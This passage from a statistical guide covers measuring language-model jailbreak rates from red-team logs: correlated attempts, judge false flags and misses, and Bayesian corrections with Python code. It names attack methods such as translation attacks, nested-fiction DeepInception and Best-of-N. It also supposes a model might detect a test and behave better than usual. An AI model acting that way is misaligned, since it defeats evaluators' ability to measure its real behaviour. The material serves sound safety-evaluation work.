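When p_J is 90%, jailbreaks come in clusters that average ten attempts, with about 1,000 attempts between one cluster and the next, so a run of 300 attempts will often fall entirely between two clusters. Negative correlation, where p_J is below p, hardly changes the result.

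### Can more clean attempts lower confidence?

A team can rarely be certain that its attempts are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out how much a small doubt about independence matters for safety-critical software that has passed every test. Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. If tests are independent, showing that the system meets this target with 99% classical confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure.

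Salako and Zhao considered three assessors with different beta priors on the failure rate, each with a mean of about 1 in 10,000. Before testing, Beta(2, 20000) gives a 60% probability that the software meets the target, Beta(1, 10000) gives 63%, and Beta(0.1, 1000) gives 83%. Each assessor also assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation between the tests and 5% to negative correlation. The assessors don't specify which failure rates go with which correlations, so Salako and Zhao searched all the joint priors that fit these beliefs and took the lowest posterior confidence that any of them allows. This method is called *conservative Bayesian inference*.

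At first this worst-case confidence rises almost as fast as confidence under independence. Then it falls behind, peaks and declines towards zero, even though every test is clean. The assessor who began with the most confidence stays close to the result under independence the longest. Doubt about negative correlation makes no noticeable difference, but any doubt about positive correlation eventually lowers confidence.

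The decline occurs because the worst-case prior assigns its 5% doubt to software whose failure rate is above the target and whose test results are perfectly correlated, so that one failure is always followed by another. Such software passes every test with probability 1 − p, which is close to 1 however long the testing lasts. Software that meets the target and has independent test results still fails occasionally, so its probability of a perfect record shrinks as tests accumulate. A long enough run of passes therefore makes the 5% case more likely.

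The same calculation works for a red team. Suppose the team's prior is BetaPrime(1, 99), which gives a 63% probability that the jailbreak rate is at most 1%. Suppose also that the team has a 5% doubt about positive correlation. The table shows the team's confidence that the rate is at most 1%. The last two columns soften the worst case in different ways.

| Clean attempts | Independent | Worst case | Worst case with p_J at most 0.9 | Perfect correlation equally likely at every rate |
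|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 100 | 86% | 79% | 81% | 84% |
| 200 | 95% | 83% | 86% | 91% |
| 300 | 98% | 82% | 86% | 92% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 65% | 84% | 87% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 17% | Almost 100% | 69% |

After 300 clean attempts, the worst-case confidence is already past its peak.

The collapse towards zero is too pessimistic for most red teams. It happens only if the team suspects correlation only in models that miss the target. A team that thinks perfect correlation is equally likely in good and bad models eventually returns to its starting confidence of 63%, and the last column shows the start of that return. This is reasonable because perfectly correlated attempts amount to a single attempt. The collapse also requires perfect correlation. If at least one jailbreak in ten is followed by a hold, enough clean attempts will eventually overcome the doubt.

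Salako and Zhao also mention preliminary results for a prior that allows a failure rate of exactly zero. These agree much better with the independent analysis, because perfect software also passes every test with certainty, so a longer log is no longer evidence for the doubt. With a 50% prior probability of a zero rate and the same 5% doubt, worst-case confidence levels off at about 91%. As noted earlier, though, a rate of exactly zero is hard to defend for a chatbot.

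The early part of the curve is worth taking more seriously. A single flaw in the test can perfectly correlate the results of 300 different requests, even when each is sent in a new conversation. The attack script may be sending garbled prompts, a filter may be running that ordinary users won't have, or the model may detect the test and behave better than usual. Each of these would keep successful jailbreaks out of the log, and a thousand more attempts of the same kind would not reveal the flaw. Salako and Zhao give similar explanations for software, including tests that are easier than real use and checks that miss failures.

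In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extended the method to logs that contain failures and found that a clean record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. In the red-team example, one jailbreak followed by a hold disproves perfect correlation. If that was the team's only doubt, a log with one isolated jailbreak in 1,000 attempts would leave it more than 99.9% confident that the rate is at most 1%, compared with 65% for the clean log in the worst case. They also found that each further failure greatly increases the testing needed, and that testing is futile for an assessor who starts with too little confidence, because clean results will eventually lower that confidence.

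The Klotz model assumes a constant overall success rate, so it can't represent a learning attacker or a patch. It also links each attempt only to the one before. Salako and Zhao recommend using it to check the i.i.d. answer. That answer is safe to use if a small doubt about independence barely changes the confidence. If the confidence changes a lot, the team has to look for a shared flaw.

Checking whether a shared cause made every attempt fail often takes less work than making more attempts. A red team can run the same script, requests and judge on an older model that it knows can be jailbroken. If this produces jailbreaks, garbled prompts are no longer a plausible explanation for finding none on the new model. This check can't show whether the new model recognises the test, so the team also needs some attempts that look like ordinary use.

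## What happens when the judge marks attempts wrongly?

The earlier sections assumed that the judge marks every attempt correctly, but actual judges flag some harmless responses and miss some harmful ones. In this section, s is the number of attempts that the judge *flagged* as jailbreaks and h is the number that it didn't. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the probability that the judge flags a real jailbreak, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the probability that it flags a hold.

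### The flagged rate

A flagged attempt is either a jailbreak that the judge recognised or a hold that it misread. Adding the two probabilities gives the flagged rate, q:

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

The ordinary update on s and h gives a posterior for q. More attempts narrow that posterior but don't bring it closer to p.

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting models that take audio input, compared its model judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 responses that people called unsafe and 43 of the 314 that they called safe, so its TPR was 98.4% and its FPR was 13.7%. This judge would still flag 13.7% of responses from a model that never failed. Misses and false flags cancel only when the true jailbreak rate p equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 89% here, and the judge overstates the rate when p is lower.

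Judge errors also make fixes look weaker. If a judge has the same error rates before and after a fix, the flagged rate changes by only (TPR − FPR) times the true change. Suppose a fix cuts the jailbreak rate from 6% to 2%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The flagged rate falls from 10.1% to 6.7%, so the odds ratio appears to be 0.64 instead of 0.32.

If the judge's error rates differ between models, a comparison can show a gap that doesn't exist. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true failure rate of 50%. The judge marks 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet one model appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. They also cite an earlier study where something similar happened. Two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's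 safe ways of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

### When two judges disagree

Two judges can give very different counts of jailbreaks for the same attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation attacks using 50 requests on each of three models, for a total of 150 cases. Keyword matching for refusal phrases counted 144 of them as jailbreaks, while a language model, Qwen3, counted 4.

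| Judge | Flagged | Posterior, flat-rate prior | Mean odds | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 144 of 150 | BetaPrime(145, 7) | 24 | 91.5% to 98.1% |
| Qwen3 model | 4 of 150 | BetaPrime(5, 147) | 0.034 | 1.1% to 6.6% |

The mean odds differ by a factor of about 700. Both posteriors are narrow and don't reflect this disagreement, because each one measures only the uncertainty that comes from having 150 cases. A case is also larger than an attempt. It consists of a request sent to one model in four languages, and it counted as a jailbreak if any of the four responses was flagged.

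The disagreement doesn't prove which judge is wrong, since the two may define success differently and nobody had validated either in this setting. Most of the sampled responses described earlier only translated the request back into English, which is strong evidence against keyword matching. But a single correction factor can't reconcile the judges, because no judge was always the stricter one. A third judge, a trained classifier, flagged 94 of the translation cases. On DeepInception, an attack that places the request inside nested fiction, it flagged none of 150, while the Qwen3 model flagged 56.

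### How many flags are real?

The odds are useful for this question. The judge's likelihood ratio, introduced earlier, is TPR / FPR, and multiplying the odds of a jailbreak by it gives

odds that a flagged attempt is a real jailbreak = r × TPR / FPR.

At a jailbreak rate of 2%, r is 1/49. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the odds that a flag is correct are 18 to 49, so only 27% of flags are correct. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would correctly flag 18 of the 20 jailbreaks and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 holds.

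A judge can have high accuracy on a test set even when many of its flags are wrong. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges against human labels. In one of the two test sets, 73 of the 330 responses were jailbreaks, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been 78% accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench reached 85.5%, but only 64.7% of its flags were correct. The best judge, JADES, splits a request into sub-questions and scores the response on each. Its published scores imply that it caught 67 of the 73 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 10 of the 257 other responses, so 87% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates and a true jailbreak rate of 1%, only 19% of its flags would be correct.

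A second judge that checks only the flagged attempts can raise the share of flags that are real. In an example from *Agentic Security* with a 5% jailbreak rate, only 14% of the flags from the pattern-matching judges described earlier are real. Adding a judge with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 10% multiplies the odds by 8.5 and raises the share to 57%. However, the pair catches only 76.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 90% for the first judge alone. Multiplying the odds this way is also valid only if the two judges make independent mistakes, and a second judge that always fails on the same responses as the first adds nothing.

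Judges do seem to share mistakes. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that one automated judge had already flagged, from four open-weight models. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, though the percentages printed beside the counts are the other way round. The researchers then ran four other judges on a balanced subset and found them barely better than chance on average. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Because all these responses had already been flagged, the accuracies don't show how the judges would do on a whole log, most of which may be plain refusals.

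Some attempts never get a proper verdict, for instance because the provider blocked the response or the judge returned an error. These attempts need their own category. *Agentic Security* found that red-team tools often log them as holds. That lowers the effective TPR, since a provider is more likely to block a response when the attack was working.

### Correcting the posterior

If the TPR and FPR are known, the exact posterior for the true odds follows from the likelihood of the flags:

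likelihood = [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)]^s × [(1 − TPR) × p + (1 − FPR) × (1 − p)]^h.

Replacing p by r / (1 + r) turns this into

(TPR × r + FPR)^s × ((1 − TPR) × r + 1 − FPR)^h × (1 + r)^(−n).

Multiplying out the first two factors gives a polynomial, c₀ + c₁r + … + cₙrⁿ. Each term, multiplied by the BetaPrime(a, b) prior, has the form

c_j × r^(a+j−1) × (1 + r)^(−(a+j)−(b+n−j)),

which is an unnormalised BetaPrime(a + j, b + n − j) density. The posterior is therefore a weighted mixture of these distributions for j = 0, 1, …, n, with

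weight of j proportional to c_j × B(a + j, b + n − j).

Here j is the number of real jailbreaks in the log, and its weight is its posterior probability. If j were known, the ordinary update would apply. With a perfect judge, only the term j = s remains. *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*, by Evans, Guttman and colleagues, expands the likelihood in the same way for medical diagnoses, using the rate instead of the odds.

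If a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags 1 of 4 attempts, and the prior on the success rate is flat, the polynomial in the odds r is (0.9r + 0.05)(0.1r + 0.95)³.

| Real jailbreaks j | Coefficient of r^j | Posterior given j | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0429 | BetaPrime(1, 5) | 14.9% |
| 1 | 0.7852 | BetaPrime(2, 4) | 68.3% |
| 2 | 0.2451 | BetaPrime(3, 3) | 14.2% |
| 3 | 0.0257 | BetaPrime(4, 2) | 2.2% |
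| 4 | 0.0009 | BetaPrime(5, 1) | 0.3% |

The flag is probably real, but there is a 15% chance that it is false and the log contains no jailbreaks. The mean odds are infinite because the last distribution in the table has an infinite mean, and giving it any positive weight makes the overall mean infinite. The same happens for every log when the prior has b = 1 and the TPR is below 100%, since the judge could have missed a jailbreak in every unflagged attempt.

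The code below applies the correction to the running example, treating its 2 jailbreaks in 50 attempts as flags.

```python
import numpy as np
from numpy.polynomial.polynomial import polymul, polypow
from scipy.special import betaln

a, b = 1, 1                      # flat prior on the rate
s, h = 2, 48                     # flagged, not flagged
tpr, fpr = 0.90, 0.05

c = polymul(polypow([fpr, tpr], s), polypow([1 - fpr, 1 - tpr], h))
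j = np.arange(len(c))            # possible numbers of real jailbreaks
w = c * np.exp(betaln(a + j, b + s + h - j))
w /= w.sum()

print(w[0])                                     # about 0.42
print(np.sum(w * (a + j) / (a + b + s + h)))    # about 0.036

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
k = rng.choice(j, size=1_000_000, p=w)
p = rng.beta(a + k, b + s + h - k)
print(np.quantile(p, [0.025, 0.5, 0.975]))      # about 0.001, 0.028, 0.116
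```

There is a 42% chance that none of the 50 attempts was a jailbreak. The mean rate falls from 5.8% to 3.6%, and the 95% interval changes from 1.2–13.5% to 0.1–11.6%. The lower end is close to zero because the judge would have raised 2.5 false flags on average if the model had held in all 50 attempts, which is more flags than it actually raised.

### When the error rates are themselves estimates

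Red teams rarely know a judge's error rates exactly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate them from a sample of responses that people have also labelled. The TPR is the share of real positives that the judge flagged and the FPR is the share of real negatives that it flagged. They then solve the flagged-rate formula for p, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

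estimated p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the running example this gives (4% − 5%) / 85%, or −1.2%, which is impossible. The usual remedy is to report zero. The mixture posterior avoids the problem because its prior allows only rates between 0 and 1.

The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of holds and jailbreaks in the hand-labelled sample. A longer log shrinks only the first term. When jailbreaks are rare, p² is tiny and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the FPR, so the labelling effort should go mostly into holds.

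A Bayesian analysis uses the labelled sample to compute beta posteriors for the two error rates, then averages over them. With flat priors, the *SARSteer* labels give Beta(44, 272) for the FPR and Beta(184, 4) for the TPR. If the same judge flags 16% of the attempts in a new log, the 95% intervals for the true jailbreak rate are approximately as follows.

| Log | Error rates treated as exact | Error rates estimated from the 500 labels |
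|---|---|---|
| 160 flags in 1,000 attempts | 0.5% to 5.5% | 0.2% to 7.5% |
| 1,600 flags in 10,000 attempts | 1.9% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 6.7% |

Ten times as many attempts barely narrow the interval in the last column. The judge's FPR could easily be close to 16%, in which case the log might contain almost no jailbreaks. Scoring more attempts with the same judge can't show whether it does.

When the flagged rate is close to the FPR, the team needs a lot of labelling to tell whether the true jailbreak rate is above zero. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a true rate of 0.5% produces a flagged rate of 5.4%. For the gap between the flagged rate and the FPR to reach 1.96 standard errors, the team needs about 11,000 attempts if it knows the FPR exactly. If it has to estimate the FPR, it needs about 21,000 attempts and as many hand-labelled holds.

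Epidemiologists had the same problem in 2020, when a Stanford team found that 1.5% of a sample from Santa Clara County tested positive for the coronavirus. The team's 95% interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened it to 0.3% to 2.4%, mainly by allowing the test's error rates to vary between laboratories. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) recommends a hierarchical model for this variation. A red team could similarly give each attack method its own FPR and use a shared prior for those rates.

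### Can error rates be reused?

Estimating a judge's error rates once and using them for every model reduces expensive hand-labelling. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of responses changes, if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is truly positive. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example where the errors also depend on the model. On biology questions from a public benchmark, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Sharing error rates between models can therefore amplify bias so much that the corrected comparison favours the wrong model with high confidence, as happened in this case study. Fiedler advises estimating TPR − FPR separately for each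 model before trusting a correction.

The flagged rate in the log sets an upper limit on the FPR, as long as the TPR is at least as high as the FPR. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* uses this to bound the FPR of a test in Slovakia's mass testing programme, by treating every positive result in the county with the lowest positive rate as if it were false. Franco's fixed disguises drew only 17 confirmed flags in 46,956 attempts on Fable 5, so the FPR of that four-of-five judging rule was at most about 0.05% on those responses. It would be wrong to apply an FPR of 4% or 5% there, measured on a test set full of borderline cases.

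Without labels, the flags can't separate the jailbreak rate from the error rates. A flagged rate of 5% could come from a perfect judge and a 5% jailbreak rate, or from a safe model and a 5% FPR. The Bayesian estimate therefore depends on the priors for the error rates, however many attempts are logged. Evans and colleagues address this by having several judges assess each case. In their simulation, 20 patients each received 10 diagnoses. The true illness rate was 12%, but single diagnoses would have suggested 29% on average. Using the repeated diagnoses, they estimated 10%. The method assumes that the judges err independently, which is doubtful for language models given the agreement on wrong verdicts in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

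### False flags under repeated attempts

Judge errors distort ASR@N more, because one false flag is enough to count a request as broken. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would count 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts each if every response was harmless and the errors were independent. The appendix on judges in *Escaping Alignment* reports that one judge flagged about 1.4% of responses to the 20 hardest prompts, that nearly all of these flags were false, and that the rate varied from prompt to prompt. At a rate of 1.4%, a request that never breaks has a 76% chance of at least one flag in 100 attempts. A forecast fitted to such flags would predict that every request eventually breaks.

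The judge's errors can change which attack looks best. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged jailbreaks that were real. This adjustment corrects for false flags but not for missed jailbreaks, so it can only lower the rate.

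When flags are rare, reading them all takes less work than estimating the FPR. In the example with a 2% jailbreak rate, a person would have to read the 67 flagged responses out of 1,000 to remove all 49 false flags. Human labels contain errors too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers reviewed 90 of their hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-benign labels.

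Missed jailbreaks are harder to deal with because they are among the unflagged attempts. If the person also reads 300 of the 933 unflagged responses and finds no jailbreaks, the 95% upper bound on the share of jailbreaks among all 933 is about 1%. The judge could therefore have missed up to about nine jailbreaks, compared with 18 confirmed. If the true rate were 0.1%, the same check would still allow for about nine missed jailbreaks, but we would expect less than one confirmed jailbreak.
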